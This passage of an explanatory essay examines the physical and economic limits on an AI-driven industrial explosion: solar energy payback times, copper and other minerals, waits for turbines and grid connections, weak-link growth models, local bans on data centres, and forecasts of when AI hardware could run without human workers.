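With today's energy mix, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, followed by electric power. In the all-solar economy, electric power has by far the longest. A fossil-fuel power station's payback time looks short because it counts only the electricity needed to build the station, while another industry supplies the fuel. A solar farm needs no fuel, but nearly all the energy it requires is used before it starts producing power.

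Switching to solar power cuts the maximum growth rate of the whole economy from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, so the doubling time rises from 7 to 17 months. Power generation alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. Compared with today's energy mix, free energy would raise the maximum only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### The least energy that materials need

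For an energy system to grow faster, building it must take less energy per watt, but no technology can make its materials with less than a certain minimum of energy. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron and oxygen, and chemists use the *Gibbs free energy* of the reaction to calculate the minimum needed to separate them. The table shows Binder's figures in megajoules per kilogram.

| Material | Energy used today | Thermodynamic minimum |
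|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon power devices | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The minimum energy needed to extract copper from its ore is below zero because the ore usually contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than freeing the metal requires. In practice, miners dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and the crushing uses far more energy than the chemical reactions.

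Today's figures make the possible savings look larger than they are, because they count electricity as the fuel burned to generate it. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely improved that ratio. Using less material therefore offers larger savings than making each kilogram more efficiently.

### Solar equipment that lasts a year

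Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their weight protects them from the weather. A longer lifespan adds little value in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, designed a solar power system to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film that resembles the sheeting farmers lay over soil. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, and machines would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of *perovskite*, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, each half a micrometre thick. One layer captures visible light and the other infrared. At a sunny site, a square metre would deliver 40 watts on average over day and night. Making a square metre of the film alone takes 4.1 megajoules, which it would generate in little more than a day.

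Power then flows through copper cables to a converter that raises the voltage, and then through aluminium lines on steel towers. To supply power at night, Binder chose *iron-air batteries*, which turn iron ore into metal when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material to store the same energy.

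The next table gives the energy needed to build the system when the power travels 1,000 kilometres. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, and this rate converts the second column into the third.

| Component | Megajoules per watt delivered | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

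Transmission accounts for most of the energy needed to build the system. If the factories stood next to the panels, the system would take about four days to generate the energy used to build it. If they were 3,000 kilometres away, it would take 28 days. Even if every material were made with the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the 1,000-kilometre system would take more than three days.

These payback times omit the factories that make the equipment. Binder compares the energy needed to build each factory with the energy that passes through it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal containing about 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even after 16 days. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because the cell works for years. At a growth rate *g*, however, the average piece of equipment is only 1/*g* old, and the economy has to recover the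 cost of building it that much sooner. Across 36 processes, this gives:

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

Here *g* is the growth rate per day. The first term is the energy in the solar equipment and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is about 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Waiting for materials and for new plants to start up raises the doubling time to 16 days. For the four designs Binder considers, with and without storage and long-distance lines, the limit stays between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds up to twelve days of transport.

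Much of this system uses familiar equipment. Overhead aluminium lines, copper cables and plastic film are mass-produced, and engineers have demonstrated converters with the required power density. But perovskite tandem cells have reached 28 percent efficiency only in the laboratory, and no large industry makes them. Binder's main open question about the batteries is their catalyst, which researchers have tested for hundreds of hours but not for a year. The robots that would build and install everything do not exist yet.

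Claude also estimated how light the factories could be and how fast robots could build them, usually in two to three weeks, but there is little evidence for these estimates. When Binder repeated the calculation with as much factory equipment as today's industries use, the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days, not counting delays. The conclusion that the energy system could double within weeks therefore depends much more on the thin panels and batteries working than on better factories.

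Even then, the limit of ten days to a month applies only to the energy system. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and chips might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

### Copper and other minerals

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the world's stock of equipment and buildings would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes of copper, as much as people have mined so far.

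Miners take the richest ore first. The average grade of copper ore, meaning the share of copper in the rock, has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Halving the grade doubles the rock miners must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes it also doubles the mining equipment they need. The table shows the result for larger economies that use copper the way today's economy does.

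| Size of economy | Grade of the ore then mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Two times | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is the least reliable because its ore grade is close to a natural threshold of about 0.1 percent. Above that grade, copper forms its own mineral grains, which mills can separate from the rest of the rock. Below it, the copper atoms are scattered inside ordinary silicate crystals, and releasing them means dissolving the rock, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. There may also be too little copper. An economy ten times larger would contain about 8 billion tonnes if copper use grew in proportion, but only an estimated 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain, including undiscovered deposits.

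An economy that large would not have enough copper ore and would have to replace much of its copper, mostly with aluminium. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Binder estimates that aluminium motors and transformers would be about 1.3 times larger. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so the main constraint is the electricity needed for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

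How fast copper can be mined is a separate problem. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, so adding 800 million tonnes in one year would take about 35 times today's output. A machine economy could need less because it would not have to duplicate the copper in houses and shops, but it would still have to expand mining greatly before it could double every year.

Most other metals are a smaller problem. Mining iron, the main material of a fast-growing economy, would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times the size. Nickel would take about 2.5 times as much in an economy five times the size. Binder expects the equipment needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to rise two- to threefold over several doublings, which would lower the economy's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

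Some rare elements would run short in particular uses:

- Dysprosium keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures. To get one kilogram, miners have to extract 50 to 100 kilograms of rare earths. Motors can do without it, but the common alternative magnets store only about a tenth as much energy.
- Iridium goes into one type of machine that makes hydrogen from water. The world's yearly output of 7 to 8 tonnes is enough for about 19 gigawatts of these machines. Another type needs no iridium.
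- Caesium and iodine are ingredients of the perovskite film. Supplying 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, would take more of each than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost, but caesium would probably require a different cell design.

One reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as is produced today would cost more than the whole economy's output, and pointed out that electronics need gold. But most gold goes into jewellery and investment, so electronics makers could draw on existing stocks for a long time.

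In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argued that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. His figures support this for iron and aluminium, which are far from any geological limit. For copper and the rare elements, his argument depends on manufacturers redesigning products as fast as the economy grows.

### Oil, gas and coal

Fossil fuels allow faster growth than today's solar farms, but oil would soon run short. Binder estimates that about a third of all the oil ever burned went into making the equipment and buildings that now exist. He uses similar estimates for gas to calculate how much fuel it would take to build a larger economy.

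| Fuel | Used so far | Remaining | Needed for two times today's economy | For five times | For ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | about 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 | impossible |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | about 150 | about 790 | 75 | 300 | 675 |

Coal is far more plentiful, with more than 10,000 billion recoverable tonnes. It gets harder to reach as surface deposits run out, and mining in an economy ten times the size might need four times as much equipment per tonne.

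A reader objected that companies can already turn gas and coal into liquid fuel, so an oil shortage need not stop growth. Binder agreed that many substitutes exist, including hydrogen, and said his estimate applied only to current production methods. Electric machines waste less energy than engines. He assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, so a full switch to electricity would raise electricity demand by only 42 percent.

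The climate limits how much gas and coal could be burned. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. Burning the gas needed to build an economy ten times the size of today's would release roughly 1,300 billion tonnes and add about 0.6 °C. Running that economy at today's emissions per dollar of output would release nearly 400 billion tonnes a year and warm the planet by about 1.7 °C per decade.

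This warming would not physically stop the first few doublings. A government that put speed first could burn coal during the build-up and switch to solar power later, harming everyone who has to live with the warming. The climate therefore constrains growth only if governments choose to limit emissions or other countries make them.

### Waiting for power and materials in 2026

Companies that want more electricity now face waits much longer than a year. Manufacturers of gas turbines, the main machines in most new gas power stations, have far more orders than they can fill. GE Vernova held orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts in mid-2026 and expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter (GE Vernova, 2026). At that rate, it would need almost six years to fill those orders and reservations. The company was already taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova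 gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

Its competitors are in a similar position. Siemens Energy quotes waits of three years or more, according to Penrod's *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive put delivery times across the industry at five years. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 110 gigawatts of orders worldwide at the end of 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 gigawatts.

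Buyers wait about five years for a turbine, and most of that is time in the queue, since dividing GE Vernova's orders by its output gives about the same wait. More factories would shorten it, but manufacturers are expanding slowly. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts of turbines in 2028 and 30 in 2030, a rate that would double output about every six years.

Gas turbine manufacturers have reason to be careful, because the end of the dot-com boom left them with factories they did not need. Utility Dive argues that demand now comes from a wider range of customers and will last longer. Siemens Energy also expects strong demand that could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). As with chipmakers, guaranteed purchases could persuade the manufacturers to expand faster, but they would also need more specialised parts, such as turbine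 blades that survive extreme heat, which only a few foundries can cast.

The table lists the main waiting times. *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives the figures for data centres, transformers and transmission lines. The figure for grid connections comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's findings on recent American projects, and the International Energy Agency calculated the figure for mines that opened in the 2010s.

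| Project | Typical wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 18–24 months | Design and construction |
| Small gas turbine | 18–36 months | Queue for factory capacity |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years | Queue for factory capacity |
| Large gas turbine | 5–6 years | Queue for factory capacity |
| Grid connection, United States | about 5 years | Studies, queues and grid upgrades |
| High-voltage line | 7–10 years or more | Permits, route planning and lawsuits |
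| Mine, from discovery to production | over 16 years | Exploration and studies, then 4–5 years of construction |

Governments could shorten the delays from permits and lawsuits by changing the rules, though voters may object, as they have to data centres. There are queues for turbines and transformers because the factories that make them are too small, but investment can expand those factories within a few years. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030.

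The delays that more money or labour could not remove are much shorter. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week, and a new furnace must be heated slowly for one to two weeks so that its lining does not crack. The waits in the table therefore do little to show that an automated economy could not grow quickly, though they are good evidence that the early years would be slow, because the first robots would have to work with existing factories, queues and laws.

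Solar power avoids some of these queues. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quoted a December 2024 industry study that found off-grid solar plants would probably power AI data centres sooner than most alternatives. The world's solar capacity has also grown much faster than turbine production, passing one terawatt in 2022 and two terawatts in 2024.

### Robots in mines and on solar farms

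Mining companies automated driving first. The Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks in its iron mines in Western Australia since 2008, and driverless trains carry the ore to port. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise both. In 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

Trucks suit automation because they repeat the same routes on private roads, where the company controls all the traffic. Mines with automated trucks need fewer drivers, but people still repair the trucks, plan and load explosives, and operate many of the diggers.

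Building solar farms is also repetitive, since crews install the same panel thousands of times. The American power company AES introduced a robot called Maximo in 2024 that lifts panels and places them on their frames. Another American company, Built Robotics, sells a machine that drives the supporting posts into the ground. Electricians still connect the panels, and crews keep the robots supplied.

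Binder's film would be easier to install than rigid panels, because a machine could unroll it without posts or frames. Power lines would be harder for robots to install. By his figures, a transmission tower takes 24 hours of work per tonne, much of it high above the ground, compared with five hours per tonne for the cables on the solar farm.

### Storage, waste heat and land

Some of Binder's readers doubted that solar power could run heavy industry. One pointed out that the four hours of battery storage in an earlier part of the series would not make solar power reliable. Binder agreed, and his later design stores about half a day's output. That is enough to cover the night, but not a week of cloud or a dark winter.

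More storage would slow the system without ruling it out. Storing three days' output would take about six times as many batteries and raise the payback time from about 10 to about 20 days. Running factories only while the sun shines would eliminate the need for batteries, but the factories would stand idle at night and the power lines would have to carry the midday peak. At 1,000 kilometres, this would raise the doubling limit from 16 to 23 days.

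Waste heat would matter later, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Generating 1,000 terawatts, about 50 times today's energy use, from nuclear or fossil fuels would add roughly 2 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than six years.

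Solar panels can add less heat, because sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose a panel reflects 5 percent of the light and turns 20 percent into electricity. On dark soil that reflects 15 percent, the panel adds heat equal to half the electricity it supplies. On bright desert sand that reflects 40 percent, the added heat is almost twice the electricity supplied. Deserts are attractive for solar power because they are sunny and few people live there, but panels may warm the planet most when built there.

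Land would become scarce at about the same stage. At 40 watts per square metre, meeting today's energy use would take about 450,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Sweden. Supplying 1,000 terawatts would take 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of all land and more than the world's cropland. Covering all land would yield only about 6,000 terawatts, between eight and nine doublings from today. If energy supply doubled every 16 days, it would reach that limit in less than five months.

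The ecological damage would begin well before then. Film laid flat on the ground blocks the light that plants need, and it contains lead. If film supplied today's energy use and had to be replaced every year, it would create about 45 million tonnes of waste annually unless factories recycled it. Copper mines would also leave more waste, since producing a tonne of metal from 0.15 percent ore requires crushing at least 670 tonnes of rock. Thicker panels that last longer would produce less waste, but each would take more energy to build, so protecting the land would slow growth.

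## Would the tasks left to people, or politics, hold growth down?

Even with enough energy and raw materials, an automated economy could run short of workers if some tasks still needed people. But if people had to do only a twentieth of today's work, and workers whose jobs were automated could switch to it, output could still grow about twentyfold. Governments and voters may slow growth sooner by refusing permits for plants, mines and power lines.

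### How weak links limit output

Some economists argue that scarce tasks, or weak links, limit total output. One of them, Charles Jones, uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his reasoning that better engines would not have saved the shuttle.

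The calculation is simplest if production needs every task in fixed proportions, like a recipe. Suppose 100 people share the work equally and machines take over a share *s* of it at no cost. The remaining tasks used to occupy 100 × (1 − *s*) people. If all 100 now do them, output can rise by a factor of at most:

1/(1 − *s*)

Automating 5 percent of the work therefore raises output by about 5 percent, automating 50 percent doubles it, and automating 95 percent raises it twentyfold. If the freed workers cannot move to the remaining tasks, output does not rise at all, because the people already doing those tasks are as busy as before.

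The ceiling is higher if producers can make do with less of a scarce task by using more of a cheap one. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average estimate for substitution between machines and workers in a review of many studies. They argue that the value for substitution between tasks should be no higher.

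When σ is below 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay where they are, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they move. The second formula assumes that people do all the tasks at the start and are equally good at each.

| Share of tasks made free | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
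| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.35 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times | 72 times | 400 times |

Jones and Tonetti's best-known examples assume that displaced workers don't take other jobs. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by at most about 2 percent. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and if AI did all of it at no cost, output would rise by less than a fifth. If the displaced office workers moved into physical jobs and doubled the workforce there, output in the same model would rise by nearly half.

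### One task in twenty

Binder replies to the weak-link argument with the same arithmetic. If people must still do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. This limit assumes that the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

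The two sides therefore accept the same arithmetic but disagree about how much work will be left to people, whether people can move to it, and how soon machines will take it over.

The work left to people should be measured by the hours it takes rather than by the number of tasks. If people still have to do one task in twenty, and that task takes a fifth of today's working time, output can rise to at most five times its present level, instead of the twenty times that would be possible if every task took equal time.

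Moving workers into the remaining jobs may also be difficult. An accountant cannot quickly become an electrician, and some of the jobs will be far from where the freed workers live. AI coaching would make retraining easier but would not help with distance. If only one in five of the freed workers could do the remaining work, the ceiling would fall from 20 to 4.8.

The third disagreement matters most in the long run. Once output reaches the ceiling, it can keep doubling every year only if the share of work left to people halves every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks per year since 1950. At that rate, the share would take about 41 years to halve, and even at the 4.2 percent they found for makers of computers and electronics, it would take more than 16. An industrial explosion would stall at the ceiling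 unless AI automated tasks far faster than earlier machines did.

These rates are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how many of them were done by machines in each decade, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business, but that minimum would fall to 0.1 points if the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's figure.

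Their forecasts vary just as widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. No real economy can have infinite income, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

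The model may make the last tasks look harder to automate than they are. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task. In practice, a task that held back the whole economy would become very expensive, so companies would concentrate their research on it. The model also doesn't separate AI that improves AI from other research. Both points suggest that automation could be faster than the model predicts, though companies might still fail to automate a task despite a strong incentive.

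*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also finds the bottleneck objection fairly weak. It argues that even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, the one-time gain in output would be very large. But it rates explosive growth this century only about as likely as not, even if AI can do nearly all tasks.

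Britain once escaped a limit of this kind. Until about 1600, British wages rose only when the population fell, because everyone depended on the same fixed amount of land. Towns and small industries grew over the next two centuries, but they still needed land for food, fuel and animal feed. Coal took up very little land, and steam engines could use it to drive machines. From about 1800, wages grew more in 60 years than in the previous 200. Land rents stayed almost flat after 1750 while the population and the stock of machinery grew quickly, which suggests that land no longer held the economy back.

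So an input that has been scarce for centuries can stop limiting growth once something else replaces it. Replacing labour may be harder, because labour has a much wider range of uses than land, and its share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. The change in Britain took decades and led to growth of a few percent a year at most.

### Physical output and GDP

Jones and Tonetti forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces for final use. Binder forecasts physical output, such as tons of steel and numbers of machines. GDP and physical output can grow at very different speeds.

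Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on human services such as childcare. If output of goods doubles every year and output of services stays the same, GDP at first grows half as fast as output of goods. But the goods become cheap, so people spend a growing share of their money on services. Once goods are only 5 percent of spending, GDP grows by about 3.5 percent a year (0.05 × ln 2), even though output of goods still doubles every year.

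Economists call the rising relative price of human services *cost disease*. If consumers were as inflexible as producers are in Jones and Tonetti's model (σ = 0.3), GDP in this example could never rise by more than 35 percent, even if the output of goods rose a thousandfold. In a real industrial explosion, the gap between growth in goods output and growth in GDP would be smaller at first, because GDP also counts new machines and factories.

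Computing has already followed this pattern. Jones notes that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. The share of business income that goes to computers has even fallen, from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent.

Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP, because an industrial explosion would radically change the prices that the conversion requires. Phil Trammell, who reviewed growth models with Korinek, told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". It is an index, and its growth depends on the prices statisticians use to weight each product.

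Physical output is a better measure than GDP of how fast chips, power stations and robots could multiply. Human tasks slow that growth only if making machines depends on them. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades, including caring for a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last is close to work a machine economy would need. GDP could therefore grow slowly because of care work while factories doubled every year. Repairs in chip plants and mines are a more serious obstacle, because a shortage of people to do them would slow both GDP and factory growth.

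One well-known low forecast of GDP growth is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his data and put the figure at 0.7 points. According to Binder, Acemoglu's forecast essentially assumed that AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023. That assumption has already failed, since by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The forecast also did not cover the case where machines can do all physical work.

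### How quickly would firms adopt the machines?

Capable machines do not change an economy until companies use them. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Many factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of materials.

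Businesses and consumers have taken up AI much faster. Binder notes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. On a podcast episode about AI in 2040, a researcher at Epoch AI said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected had not yet appeared. But this evidence is about software, which a company can start using within a day. Robots need factories, spare parts and often a new building layout, so electric motors may be the closer comparison.

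Binder argues that slow adoption matters little, for two reasons. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he considers a few years' delay in adoption negligible by comparison. He also expects such AI to fit into firms more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new kind of machine, since it could work out for itself how to be useful.

The first reason holds if the delay is five years, but not if it is fifty. However, a few determined investors could build new automated plants from scratch without waiting for every old factory to convert. In Binder's simple model of the build-up, relying on these investors alone delays growth by years rather than decades. Reluctant firms would therefore slow growth much less than they did with electricity.

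### Permits, safety rules and local votes

New plants need permits as well as money. A permit that takes three years delays the first plant by three years, but it need not slow growth after that, because a company can apply for the next permits while it waits. A limit on the number of permits slows growth more. If authorities each year approved new power stations equal to a tenth of today's capacity, capacity would take ten years to double and another twenty to double again, however quickly robots could build.

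Safety rules can also create weak links. If the law required one licensed supervisor for every hundred robots, the number of supervisors would limit the number of robots, even if the robots no longer needed supervision.

Forethought summarises Binder's result as doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that add costs, since his data come from American firms that already comply with many of them, but less so for rules that forbid construction. His faster estimates assume that AI eliminates all regulatory waiting. Voters could also demand that more of the output go to consumption, which would slow growth less than a building ban. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that consumes 80 percent of its output still doubles its utilities in under six years, if new plant starts work immediately.

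Opposition to data centres is already winning local votes. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 of the results favoured limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the measures that passed. Several partial bans in Ohio apply to centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In an earlier vote, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban, according to Fox Business.

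*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, and also worried about water, noise and how much land the centres use. In a poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, so this opposition comes from people with some experience of them.

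A town's ban usually moves a project rather than stopping it. State governments could do more, but they have gone in different directions. Maine's legislature voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to MultiState, which tracks state laws. In Texas, voters elected a governor who had called for a moratorium until lawmakers could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

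The votes are good evidence that local residents can block parts of the hardware layer, but weak evidence that a whole country would. An industrial explosion would need far more land, mines and power lines than data centres do today, so it would affect many more people. It would also produce more wealth to compensate them.

### Could restraint last?

Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation but doubts that regulation could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, companies would build next door. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots, and the temptation to use them would never go away.

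A country that abstained would lose little at first, but its losses would then rise steeply. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other doubles every year. After five years, the second is about 28 times as large as the first. But by Binder's estimate, the first doubling would take four to five years, so governments would have some time to negotiate before the gap became large.

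States have held back profitable technologies before, sometimes for a long time. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that progress can stall or reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas. Three cases suggest when restraint lasts:

- **Firearms in Japan.** From the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers restricted both gun-making and foreign trade. They kept this up for over two hundred years without a close military rival, until American warships arrived in 1853.
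- **Nuclear power in Germany.** Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, while neighbouring France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors. The closures raised costs but did not leave Germany at the mercy of its neighbour.
- **CFCs.** Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out these profitable refrigerants because they damage the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. Manufacturers had substitutes, the treaty restricted trade with outsiders, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air.

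The first two cases support Binder, because neither country faced a rival that could use the technology to overwhelm it until American ships reached Japan. A country that gave up automated industry would face such a rival within years. CFCs are the best counterexample, since restraint held worldwide, but giving them up was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an economy that doubles every year would be.

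Enforcement might be easier than Binder suggests, though. Satellites can detect mines, factories and solar farms, and an automated economy could at first grow only where advanced chips were available. Only one company makes the machines that print the best chips, so a few governments acting together could deny those chips to everyone else. Binder's argument is therefore stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against a delay of several years, which might last until other countries learned to make the most advanced chips themselves or do without them.

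## When could AI hardware stop needing human hands?

Forecasts of when AI could run and expand its own hardware without people range from about 2030 to never. Several forecasters now expect AI to match the best human experts at cognitive work within a few years, but they disagree by decades about how long machines would then need to take over the physical work.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. On her forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10 percent. His median was fifty years, or about 2076, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

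Cotra expects companies to automate physical and cognitive work at the same time, and AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Once AI can do every job in the hardware layer, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated, its companies are keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. This argument is stronger for chip designers than for mines and power companies, which need permits no matter who owns them.

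Lee thinks engineers must first build a robot that matches the human body in dexterity, cost and durability, and that they are nowhere close. He expects manufacturers to then take another 10 to 20 years to go from that prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Even if the prototype appeared tomorrow, the scale-up would last until at least 2036.

His evidence is that robots that already work have spread slowly. Starship's meal-delivery robots are still uncommon, although their hardware worked six years ago. Waymo has working driverless cars but will need years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. Both cases suggest a long scale-up, but delivering meals earns little. Collier, the moderator, pointed out that automating a chip plant would be far more profitable, so companies would probably push harder to do it.

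Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is consistent with rapid growth in robot production. Cotra asked him to imagine robots with bodies as good as ours, with 1,000 made in the first year and production doubling every year after that. The total made would pass 10 million in the 14th year, 100 million in the 17th and a billion in the 20th. Lee agreed that such a trend is predictable once it starts, but said that nobody can forecast when robots will become easy to repair. The two therefore differ mainly over when the growth will start and how many robots are needed.

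Cotra also sees a route that bypasses humanoids, in which very intelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She does not think anyone can rule this out. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to make such machines eventually, but he thinks it might take decades. Evidence about factories is of little use in judging this route, so a reader who considers it likely has reason to expect an earlier date than a forecast based on robot production would give.

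### How many people would be enough?

Lee expects the weaker milestone, an economy in which AI directs human workers, at least a decade before full self-sufficiency. Based on his median forecast for full self-sufficiency, that would be the mid-2060s or earlier. He hopes people would refuse to live this way.

Cotra asked whether a few thousand people alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee first said it would take tens of millions, then said he did not know whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

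Cotra and Lee may be counting different things. Cotra is interested in the people that AI depends on, while Lee's examples include logging and the many products of a modern civilisation, some of which serve only human consumers. The number of people needed also depends on how many sites must have someone on hand. Covering one post day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. At one post per site, a hardware layer with 10,000 sites would need 42,000 people, and one with a million sites would need 4.2 million. If each crew could look after ten nearby sites, 10,000 sites would need only about 4,200 people. These site counts are illustrative, but a workforce in the "thousands" is possible only if the supply chain is short or most breakdowns can wait for a visit.

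The definition matters even for people who agree about the technology. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) says that a change of definition can double or triple the median waiting time for forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years. She points out that removing all human workers from any major sector today would cut its output by 100 percent, and she uses the term *adequacy* for the first moment when machines could produce something alone, however little. A hardware layer could reach adequacy while producing a small fraction of its former output. To be self-sufficient, it would also have to repair itself faster than it wore out.

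### What would change their minds?

Both named signs to watch over the next two to three years. The table compares these with the situation in late 2026.

| Sign | Who would watch it | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better robot hands | Cotra | Tesla still calls the hand the hardest part of its hardware |
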